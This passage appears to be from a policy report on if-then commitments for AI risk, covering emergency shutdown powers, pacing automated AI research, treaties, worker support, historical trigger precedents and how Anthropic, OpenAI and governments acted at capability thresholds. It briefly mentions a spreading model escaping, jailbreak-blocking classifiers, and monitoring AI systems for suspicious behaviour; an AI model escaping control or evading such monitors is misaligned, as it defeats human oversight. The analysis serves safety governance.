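A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is heavy for the smallest system covered, which would earn about $1.4 million a day. But a system with revenue above $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the maximum fine. A penalty set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

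Other bills could determine whether states have such powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government block models and override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would originally have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An outline published on 19 November would instead let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that the revised text had not yet appeared.

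Any of these powers could be misused. A minister who can shut down an AI system that millions of people rely on can also threaten a company for political reasons. ARI would allow emergency orders but require prompt court review. This seems reasonable if the order takes effect at once and the court reviews it within days, because waiting for a hearing could let a spreading model escape. The court would still need a standard for judging the order, which is another reason to define the trigger in law.

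### Pacing AI research

A shutdown is designed for a model that is already causing trouble. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about a slower-moving danger, the automation of AI research. They claimed that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good way to address them. Rather than request a slowdown, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

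IFP examined these claims and found empirical support for the first, though it noted that Epoch AI's benchmarking had shown no recent acceleration as of August. METR's later findings at Anthropic strengthen that claim. The other two rest more on qualitative arguments. Automation could bring dangerous capabilities before defences are ready and leave people less able to oversee AI systems, but nobody can yet measure how likely this is. Slowing down would also delay benefits such as new medicines.

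IFP therefore recommends an if-then version of pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into other work, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. AI might still progress much faster than it does today, but the aim would be to prevent jumps in hacking ability as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

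This approach might appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who doubts that research automation will go far can accept a threshold they expect nobody to cross, and someone who fears it gets a response if it happens. But their agreement depends on where the threshold is, and IFP leaves that open. It also leaves open which activities to pace, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how long officials would have to decide.

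Cotra's simple model gives a rough estimate of how much computing power would have to be moved away from experiments. In the model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments. If AI multiplies labour by ten, returning discovery to its old rate would require cutting that computing power by 90%. Holding discovery to twice the old rate would require a 60% cut, since √(10 × 0.4) = 2. Either cut would be a huge change for a company in a competitive market, and modest incentives probably wouldn't be enough to achieve it.

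Officials would also have trouble checking that the resources had moved, because serving customers and generating training data for the next model can both involve running an existing model on the same chips. Safety research can also improve capabilities.

IFP addresses part of this problem by proposing preparations that would be worthwhile even if the worst risks never materialised. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, along with a consortium to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. These measures would provide resources for a response without committing anyone to carry it out.

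### Treaties written before a crisis

A country will find it hard to slow its companies if their foreign competitors carry on. Governments might agree to common limits after a frightening incident, but treaties usually take years to negotiate. Chatham House has suggested that diplomats draft treaties in advance, so that governments can adopt them while they are focused on a crisis.

Nuclear safety provides an encouraging precedent for preparing treaties in advance. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and its drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published before the accident. But reporting accidents is a fairly small sacrifice. A treaty that required countries to suspend valuable research would meet much more resistance, even if its text were ready.

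A ready-made treaty also binds nobody until governments sign it, so it works better as a response to an incident than to an early warning. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would have countries sign in advance. Developers training models above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

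Much then depends on who decides what is unacceptable. The country whose company has reached the threshold would lose most from a pause and would probably know the most about the model. It could use a veto to block the response, but it might refuse to join a treaty that didn't give it one. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over where thresholds lie, or whether someone has crossed them, can prevent collective action, as it has in climate negotiations. A treaty could reduce such disagreement by naming the tests and the institutes that will run them, though outdated tests would then be harder to replace.

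Both kinds of treaty need a way to detect cheating. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 may provide another forum. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can pursue during that presidency.

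### Support for workers

Responses to job losses may look easier to automate, because governments already collect employment statistics and pay benefits. The United States has an automatic trigger for extended unemployment benefits under the Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970. Unemployed people in a state can receive up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the state's insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years. That rate counts only people claiming regular benefits. States can also choose a trigger based on total unemployment, which generally requires a rate of at least 6.5% and an increase of at least 10% over the same period in either of the previous two years.

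This response is nearly complete because the law specifies the payment, the agencies that make it, the source of the money, and the conditions for starting and stopping. No legislature has to vote when unemployment rises. But Congress designed the law for recessions, and AI could affect jobs differently.

Suppose American employers respond to AI by hiring fewer office workers rather than laying people off. After a few years, white-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 and is 1.5 million below its earlier trend, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

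The benefit triggers could easily miss this. In this example, total employment rises by 3.7 million because growth elsewhere outweighs the white-collar decline. People who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance, so a graduate who can't find a first job doesn't appear in the insured rate. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs meant one more person looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points in a labour force of roughly 170 million, for example from 4.5% to 5.4%, which is still well short of 6.5%.

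An AI-specific trigger would require showing that AI caused the losses. In the example, higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring could also explain part of the gap. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. Since the people affected were never hired, they can't point to an employer that replaced them.

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme shows what attribution involves. Groups of workers who lost their jobs could petition for support, and the Labor Department investigated whether imports or moving work abroad had contributed to the layoffs. Investigators could examine a particular workplace and its layoffs, but with AI they would often have to estimate how many people a company would have hired if the technology had not existed.

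A government needs good evidence that AI is destroying jobs before it taxes AI companies or restricts a use of AI on those grounds, but it can help people find work whatever the reason they are out of work. A trigger for support could therefore be defined by hiring in particular occupations, without reference to AI. For example, if entry-level hiring in office jobs stayed 20% below its 2019 level for two quarters, the Labor Department could offer wage subsidies and training places to first-time jobseekers as well as laid-off workers. These figures are illustrative, and officials would need to test them against past data to see how often they would have caused false alarms.

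The comparison uses a fixed year so that support does not end while hiring is still low. The existing law compares unemployment with the previous two years, so extended benefits can stop when unemployment is still high but no longer rising. For this reason, Congress let states use a three-year comparison after the 2008 financial crisis. If AI permanently reduced hiring in some occupations, a moving baseline would soon fall to the new level and support would end. A fixed baseline would keep the programme running, perhaps long after most workers had moved into other jobs, so the law should also set a date by which legislators must decide whether to renew the programme.

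## How firmly a government can bind itself and still revise

A government may have a response ready and still not want to use it when a model crosses the threshold. By then a company may be earning billions from the model, and the officials who wrote the plan may have left. Through precommitment, a government binds itself now to a later action, so that backing out is difficult or carries a penalty. But AI changes quickly, so the government also needs a way to correct the rules that bind it.

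### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one today but the government will have good reason to abandon it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even if officials never change their goals and fully understand the effects of their decisions. It happens because people act now partly on what they expect the government to do later.

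One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government builds levees. People foresee this and build there anyway.

A promised limit on a profitable AI model could fail in the same way. Suppose a government says it will block any model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, unless the developer has built strong safeguards. As an illustration, say that building them during development would cost $1 billion. Selling the model without them would do an expected $6 billion of harm to the public, while blocking it until the company had added them would cost the country $8 billion in lost services, wages and taxes. If the company believes the threat, it builds the safeguards and the country loses only $1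 billion. But if the company develops the model without them, the government does better by allowing the sale, because $6 billion is less than $8 billion, and a company that expects this won't build the safeguards.

A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's model shows where the conflict comes from. Let *x* be the company's early decision about safeguards, *π* the government's later policy, and *S* the country's welfare, which depends on both. Once the company has made its decision, the government picks the policy at which ∂*S*/∂*π* = 0, meaning that no small change in policy would improve welfare. Someone planning in advance would also count the effect of the expected policy on the company, and would choose the policy at which:

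∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*π*) = 0

The added term is the value of the safeguards the company builds because it expects the policy. A government that waits to decide ignores this term, since by then its decision can't change what the company did. If the company would have acted the same way regardless, the term is zero and the government loses nothing by waiting.

The promise can work even if the company isn't certain the government will keep it. If a block would cost the company $4 billion, it should pay for the safeguards once it thinks the chance of a block is above 25%. But if the company doesn't respond, perhaps because nobody knows how to build good enough safeguards, a government that has bound itself would have to block the model and lose $8 billion instead of $6 billion. With these figures, binding is better on average if the chance that the company responds is above 2/7, or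 about 29%.

A government can sometimes avoid the problem by regulating the earlier decision. Kydland and Prescott point out that people build on the flood plain only because no law forbids it. Similarly, a government could require safeguards before a large training run begins, when the company has less to lose and the public isn't yet using the model. This works only if officials know in advance which training runs will need safeguards.

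In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a possible promise by the United States never to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. They say rivals might not believe it for two reasons: the gain from breaking the promise could come to exceed any penalty, and the people in charge, or their aims, could change. Both reasons also apply to a limit that a government sets on a domestic company. A minister who would have resigned if the promise were broken may be replaced by one who never made it, and voters who like using the model may not punish the successor for breaking it.

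### Five ways to bind a government

The table lists five ways for a government to bind itself, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | Who can undo it | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The speaker or a successor | Embarrassment and perhaps some votes |
| Published plan | The ministry or leader that issued it | A public explanation |
| Statute that permits action | The official who holds the power, by not using it | Often nothing, though a court may ask for reasons |
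| Statute that acts unless stopped | The legislature, by passing another law | Time, a majority and a recorded vote |
| Treaty | The government, usually by giving notice and leaving | Damaged relations, and other countries may drop their own limits |

An American executive order is closer to a published plan than to a statute, because the next president can revoke it with a signature, as happened to the 2023 order on AI.

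The biggest difference in the table is between a statute that permits action and one that triggers action unless someone stops it. The proposed shutdown powers described earlier would only permit action, so a minister could decline to act without needing anyone's consent. A company deciding whether to pay for safeguards would still have to guess what the minister would do.

If a statute triggers a response automatically, opponents have to act to stop it. In the United States, they need a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. In Britain, a government with a secure majority can repeal a law quickly, so the same statute would bind it less.

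A treaty's place at the bottom of the table is also debatable. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. An AI treaty would bind a government more tightly if the government also wrote the limits into domestic law, or if leaving would free a rival to build something dangerous.

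### Keeping a firm rule up to date

Firmer promises are more believable, but mistakes in them are harder to correct. If officials can raise a threshold whenever they like, a company approaching it may lobby them instead of preparing to comply. If changing the threshold requires a new treaty, the rule may remain in force after the technology it describes is outdated, as is already starting to happen with compute thresholds.

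*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that governments have a way to replace a metric as well as update its value, and that they choose thresholds that match the purpose of the law. Together, these recommendations suggest a way to keep a rule both firm and current. A statute could cover models able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and fix the response to such models. An agency could then choose the test for that ability and replace it when a better one appeared, without changing what the legislature had committed to do.

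An agency that can change a test can also weaken it, so the statute should limit how the agency uses that power. One safeguard is to run the old and new tests on the same models and publish the results. Another is to let stricter tests take effect at once but delay looser ones, and never apply a looser test to a model that has already crossed the threshold. Stricter tests should not face the same delay because AI advances so quickly. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 3.5 months, it would more than triple during a six-month wait.

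An escape clause lets the government depart from a rule under stated conditions. An exception for "the national interest" would cover almost any profitable model, so the rule would barely constrain the government. A narrower clause might suspend a limit for 30 days if two independent laboratories found that the test had given a false alarm.

An expiry date ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. This clears away obsolete rules, but a company's allies can end a useful one by delaying the vote, and the company may wait for it to lapse. With a scheduled review, the rule stays in force until someone changes it, so delay doesn't end it. However, an obsolete rule can survive if the reviewers never agree on a replacement.

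### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the main central banks cut interest rates almost to zero. To encourage spending, they tried to convince people that rates would stay low. A promise to keep rates low could be time-inconsistent, because a central bank might want to raise them as soon as the economy recovered.

The Federal Reserve (2012) announced in December that it expected to keep its main rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%. This guidance applied only if projected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5% and people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable. In projections the Federal Reserve published at the time, 13 of its 19 policymakers expected the first rate rise in 2015.

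The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) set out a similar promise. The Bank did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5% until unemployment fell to 7%. It called 7% a "threshold" rather than a "trigger" because reaching it would lead policymakers to reconsider the rate without obliging them to raise it. This report calls that a reassessment trigger. Three "knockouts" could end the promise early: a forecast that inflation would probably be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay near its target, or a serious threat to financial stability. A separate committee would judge the threat to financial stability and publish its conclusion.

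In August 2013, the Bank of England forecast that unemployment would stay above 7% until summer 2016, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. Unemployment fell below the 7% threshold in February 2014, about six months after the promise. Almost half a million more people had found work, but productivity had hardly improved. The bank's *Inflation Report* (2014) estimated that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP. The bank therefore kept its rate at 0.5% and replaced the threshold with broader guidance. An automatic trigger would have raised rates despite the spare capacity.

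The Federal Reserve also dropped its unemployment threshold before reaching it. In March 2014, the Federal Reserve (2014) said that it would instead consider "a wide range of information" and that its intentions had not changed. Unemployment was then 6.7%, according to *Yellen defends Fed's decision to forgo unemployment threshold* (Pathe, 2014). Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the new guidance, arguing that it weakened the credibility of the commitment to 2% inflation and created uncertainty about policy (*Statement on Dissenting Vote*, Minneapolis Fed, 2014).

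Both central banks kept their promises. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in December 2015 and the Bank of England in November 2017, long after unemployment had fallen below the original thresholds. But this is only weak evidence that the thresholds constrained them, since neither bank seems to have wanted to raise rates earlier. The episode is more useful as a warning about indicators. Unemployment was easy to measure and widely understood, but it became a poor guide to spare capacity within months of the British promise.

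### Medicare's warning and Medicare's payment formula

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, is a harder test because its triggers called for unpopular choices. The programme is funded partly by payroll taxes and premiums and partly by general revenue, and a 2003 law created a warning about the cost to general revenue. Medicare's trustees issue the warning if they project, in two consecutive annual reports, that general revenue will cover more than 45% of spending in the current year or any of the next six. The president is then supposed to propose legislation within 15 days of the next budget, and Congress is supposed to consider it under a fast procedure.

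The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) lists warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to 2021. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) reports the ninth in a row, for a total of 16. By April 2022, only one warning had led a president to submit a proposal, and Congress had enacted no law in response to any.

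Politicians could easily ignore the warning because nothing in the law would cut spending or raise taxes if they did nothing. George W. Bush, who signed the law, objected that Congress could not make a president propose legislation, though he submitted the only proposal, in February 2008. That July, the House voted to suspend its fast-track procedure for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it did the same for the next one. The Obama administration treated the requirement as advisory.

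The indicator also did not reliably track savings to general taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service used estimates for 2012, when general revenue covered 50.5% of spending, to compare ways of getting down to 45%. Congress could have raised payroll taxes by $32.5 billion, cut spending on hospital and similar care by $59 billion, or cut spending on doctors and outpatient care by $108.2 billion. Either of the first two options would have reached 45% without saving general taxpayers any money, because payroll taxes pay for most hospital care.

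Medicare's formula for paying doctors, known as the sustainable growth rate, was much more binding. Congress enacted it in 1997. Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR* explains that if total spending on doctors exceeded a target based on economic growth, the formula reduced all their payments. The cuts were automatic, and stopping them required a new law.

The formula required cuts every year from 2002. According to Hahn (2010), in *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, Congress allowed a 4.8% cut that year and then began overriding the formula. Becker's Hospital Review's *How physician fees have changed in the last 40 years* counts two interventions in 2003 and 2004 and 15 more between 2006 and 2014. Many of these only postponed the problem. The gap between actual payments and those under the formula grew, and by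 2015 the scheduled cut had reached 21.2%. It technically took effect on 1 April, as Twiddy (2015) notes, but two weeks later Congress repealed the formula and cancelled the cut. The replacement law set fixed annual payment changes, according to the American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*.

Congress had to act repeatedly to stop the formula, whereas it could ignore the funding warning by doing nothing. The formula may also have restrained spending even while Congress was overriding it. Brookings reports that the temporary fixes kept increases in doctors' pay below inflation, perhaps because doctors were bargaining under the threat of a large cut. But the formula failed to make Congress carry out the planned response after the first cut.

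### The 2009 pandemic phases

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza. Phase 6, the highest, required sustained community spread in at least two WHO regions, but the illness did not have to be severe. WHO declared phase 6 for swine flu on 11 June, although most cases were mild. Several European governments had signed contracts that committed them to buying vaccines once WHO declared phase 6.

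The threshold worked as defined, but many of the responses attached to it were better suited to a deadlier virus. At WHO's annual assembly in May, Britain, Japan and other countries had asked it to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. Waiting would have meant departing from its published definition, but declaring a pandemic could trigger expensive purchases for a mild disease.

WHO had also updated its guidelines in April, the month the outbreak became widely known. It denied accusations that the update had removed references to severity from its definition of a pandemic (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010). A review panel later found that WHO had performed well in many ways, but called its pandemic definition and phases "needlessly complex" and criticised it for keeping the members of its advisory committee secret (Cheng, 2011, *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*).

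WHO has since replaced the six phases with four and advised countries to base their actions on their own assessments of risk. One global announcement is now less likely to commit every country to the same response, but countries also have more room to delay. For AI, the closest parallel would be a response suited only to the most harmful uses of a capability but triggered by how widely the capability had spread.

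### Flood defences on the Thames and in the Netherlands

Flood planners have been better at revising their plans without abandoning them. England's Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect London and the surrounding area until the end of the century. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and fully reviews the plan about every ten years. If the indicators change faster than expected, it can start planned work earlier.

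The first full review led the agency in 2023 to move the deadline for raising riverside defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Raising them earlier would let the barrier close less often, which would leave more time to maintain it. Because the dates were expected to move, the agency could change the deadline without waiting for a flood or declaring the original plan a failure.

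Since 2017, Dutch law has set a minimum standard and a stricter signalling value for each stretch of the country's main flood defences. For example, a dike might have a minimum standard of a 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding per year and a signalling value of 1 in 3,000. If its estimated chance of flooding rises above 1 in 3,000, the authorities begin preparing to reinforce it, so that they have time to design and build the reinforcement before the dike falls below the minimum standard.

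An AI law could copy this arrangement by requiring a developer to start building safeguards at one capability level and have them working at the next. But AI is much less predictable than the sea, and a company can influence a capability test. The hardest decisions in the flood plans are also still to come. The Environment Agency expects to choose the Thames Barrier's long-term replacement or upgrade around 2040, and a future government could still refuse to pay for it.

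### Why some triggers held

Making a response automatic helps, but it wasn't enough to save Medicare's payment formula. The automatic unemployment benefits described earlier have lasted since 1970, probably in part because, when unemployment crosses the threshold, they pay people who need money and spread the cost across many employers and taxpayers. When Medicare's formula operated, doctors lost income immediately while each taxpayer gained very little, so doctors had a much stronger reason to lobby Congress than taxpayers did.

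A limit on a profitable AI model looks more like the payment formula. The company and its customers would feel the loss at once, but most people would never know whether the limit had prevented a disaster. None of the cases here shows a government repeatedly carrying out an automatic response that imposed large losses on a well-organised group. There are too few cases to conclude that it can't be done, but a government should not assume that passing a statute will be enough.

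The size of the response probably mattered too, since Congress accepted a 4.8% cut in doctors' payments but not one of 21.2%. This is another reason to attach milder responses to earlier thresholds, so that a government never has to choose between doing nothing and shutting down a product that millions of people use. A gradual approach wouldn't work for a model that could cause a catastrophe within days. For such a model, the more drastic response would have to be ready from the start, and the government would need to settle in advance who pays for the disruption.

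Several thresholds also lost support because the indicator no longer measured what it was chosen to measure. Unemployment fell without using up the economy's spare capacity, and influenza spread widely without being very severe. Reassessment triggers handle this better than automatic ones, but they also make it easier to avoid an unpleasant response. A government could combine the two by making a temporary restriction automatic and requiring officials to decide whether to extend it. If they had not decided within 60 days, for instance, the restriction would continue, so that a company could not end it by delaying the review.

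Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Politicians ignored the warnings from Medicare's trustees, but the trustees kept issuing them, partly because the law gave them a formula and an annual deadline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against leaving this decision to AI companies. It cites an earlier AI law in New York under which companies judged for themselves whether the law covered them, and few reported that it did. An AI statute should therefore give the decision to an outside body and set a deadline for publishing the result.

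A legislature may sometimes override the response, and the terms of the override matter. Congress repeatedly postponed cuts to doctors' payments without fixing the formula, so each delay made the next decision harder. An AI law could let legislators exempt one named model for 90 days, require the company to add safeguards during that time, and keep the threshold in force for every other model. To change the threshold itself, legislators would have to act separately and explain what better measurement would replace it.

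## What happened when AI thresholds were reached

AI companies have been publishing capability thresholds since September 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Governments have mostly set thresholds on training compute instead. Models have since reached or come close to several of these thresholds, so the promised responses can be compared with what companies and governments did.

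### Stronger safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its policy required the third level, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company also had to use ASL-3 if it had not yet established that a model was far enough below this threshold.

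That condition mattered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that a successor might. It had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards and kept testing. It said it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

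To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and answers as they appear and block dangerous help with weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably extract one step after another, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. To prevent theft of the model's weights, the company used more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights fill a very large file, a low limit makes stealing them slow. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

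Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised the company for changing its commitments around this time. Anthropic still did most of what it had promised, including the expensive parts, but the security requirement did not bind it tightly, because the company could narrow it about a week before it applied.

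OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with extra monitoring and filters for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. Each time, OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

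In all of these cases, the company acted because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. A government could copy this by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold, so that a long argument over inconclusive tests would not delay the response. But the safeguards would apply to more and more harmless models. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, predicted that developers would find it increasingly hard to show that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Painter gave the example of research tasks designed to take a person eight hours. After METR had spent months developing them, AI models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours.

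Painter also said that executives tend to treat safety and security as nice extras, but hire more people to work on them once a policy makes them a condition for building the next model. Anthropic later gave a similar account of its own experience. Outsiders rarely see this effect, and both Painter and Anthropic have an interest in the policies looking useful, but the classifiers and security controls are at least concrete results.

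### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic had also promised to pause training if it could not build the required safeguards in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise. Karnofsky, who gave the weapons-adviser example above, led the rewrite.

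| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state hackers | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research automation | Threshold at replacing an entry-level researcher, with a written case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress, with no such case promised |
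| Competitors' safeguards | Anthropic may weaken its own if a rival's are worse | Anthropic will try to match a rival's if they are better and cost about the same |
| Publications | Reports on each model's capabilities | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals |

The company kept all the safeguards it already had, including ASL-3. What it gave up were promises about future models.

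Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company could still apply its own safeguards as a precaution, but it had hoped to persuade governments and competitors to act by showing that a threshold had been crossed, and uncertain results are not very persuasive.

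Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements on its own. It cited RAND's judgement that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it to pause.

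Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post explaining the policy's third version, conceded that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

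Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable. He added that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to accept it partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If the promise to pause had stayed in the policy, they argue, Anthropic would probably have used the exception and then had a reason to play down the risk its model added.

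That defence is reasonable, but accepting it means admitting a serious weakness in if-then commitments. Anthropic carried out the response it could manage and withdrew the most burdensome one before it was due, much as Congress accepted a small cut to doctors' payments and cancelled the large one. Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict this for any promise that becomes harder to keep as the time to keep it approaches. The episode doesn't show that a pause would have been right, or that a company would break a promise that the law also enforced on its competitors.

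### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in its *S-1/A-2*, an amended prospectus for its share offering, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the rule behind this decision. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A single model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2,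 probably did not meet the threshold. The filing is compatible with that statement because it concerned the trend rather than a particular model.

Letting expectations count gives an earlier warning, because the research behind an acceleration is finished by the time benchmark scores reveal it. On 2 November, Anthropic added to the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

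Outsiders, however, can't check an expectation. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts, but redactions kept it from describing them. A regulator using such a threshold would need access to the forecasts and a record of how accurate earlier ones had been.

Anthropic had promised a fairly mild response. It would pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which include keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems. It would also work on security, test its models' alignment more systematically, and report on progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had already completed one related goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October. The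 goal required the system to match the combined findings of the outside hackers the company pays.

Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated that page, which still listed the July version as the current policy, on 2 December.

Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the industry should slow down enough to develop AI safely. His proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Outside evaluators had begun working inside the company, but he had committed to that before the threshold was met. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by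 Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company will publish further policy proposals on the pace of development.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), based on the first version of the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that AI improving AI was its core business plan. If so, reaching the threshold is a business success as well as a danger. Anthropic has not broken its promise, because it never promised to slow down at this point. The weak part of this branch is the response attached to the threshold.

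### Three compute thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including how they protected the models and what safety tests had found. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action due within 270 days.

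President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the threshold about a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first public model known to have crossed it. Some companies may already have had to report, because the order also covered planned or ongoing training. The episode is weak evidence about whether the threshold was a good one.

The Trump administration later returned to voluntary testing of models before release. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY. An executive order in June formalised the option of such reviews. The administration had shelved an earlier draft after officials and companies raised concerns about its effect on innovation.

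California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as Biden's order but lets companies decide most of the response. A large developer that trains a model above this threshold must publish and follow its own policy for managing catastrophic risks. It may change the policy if it publishes the new version with its reasons. California can therefore penalise a company for ignoring the thresholds in its current policy, but not for replacing them with weaker ones. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document to meet these requirements, so its voluntary policy can differ from its legal obligations.

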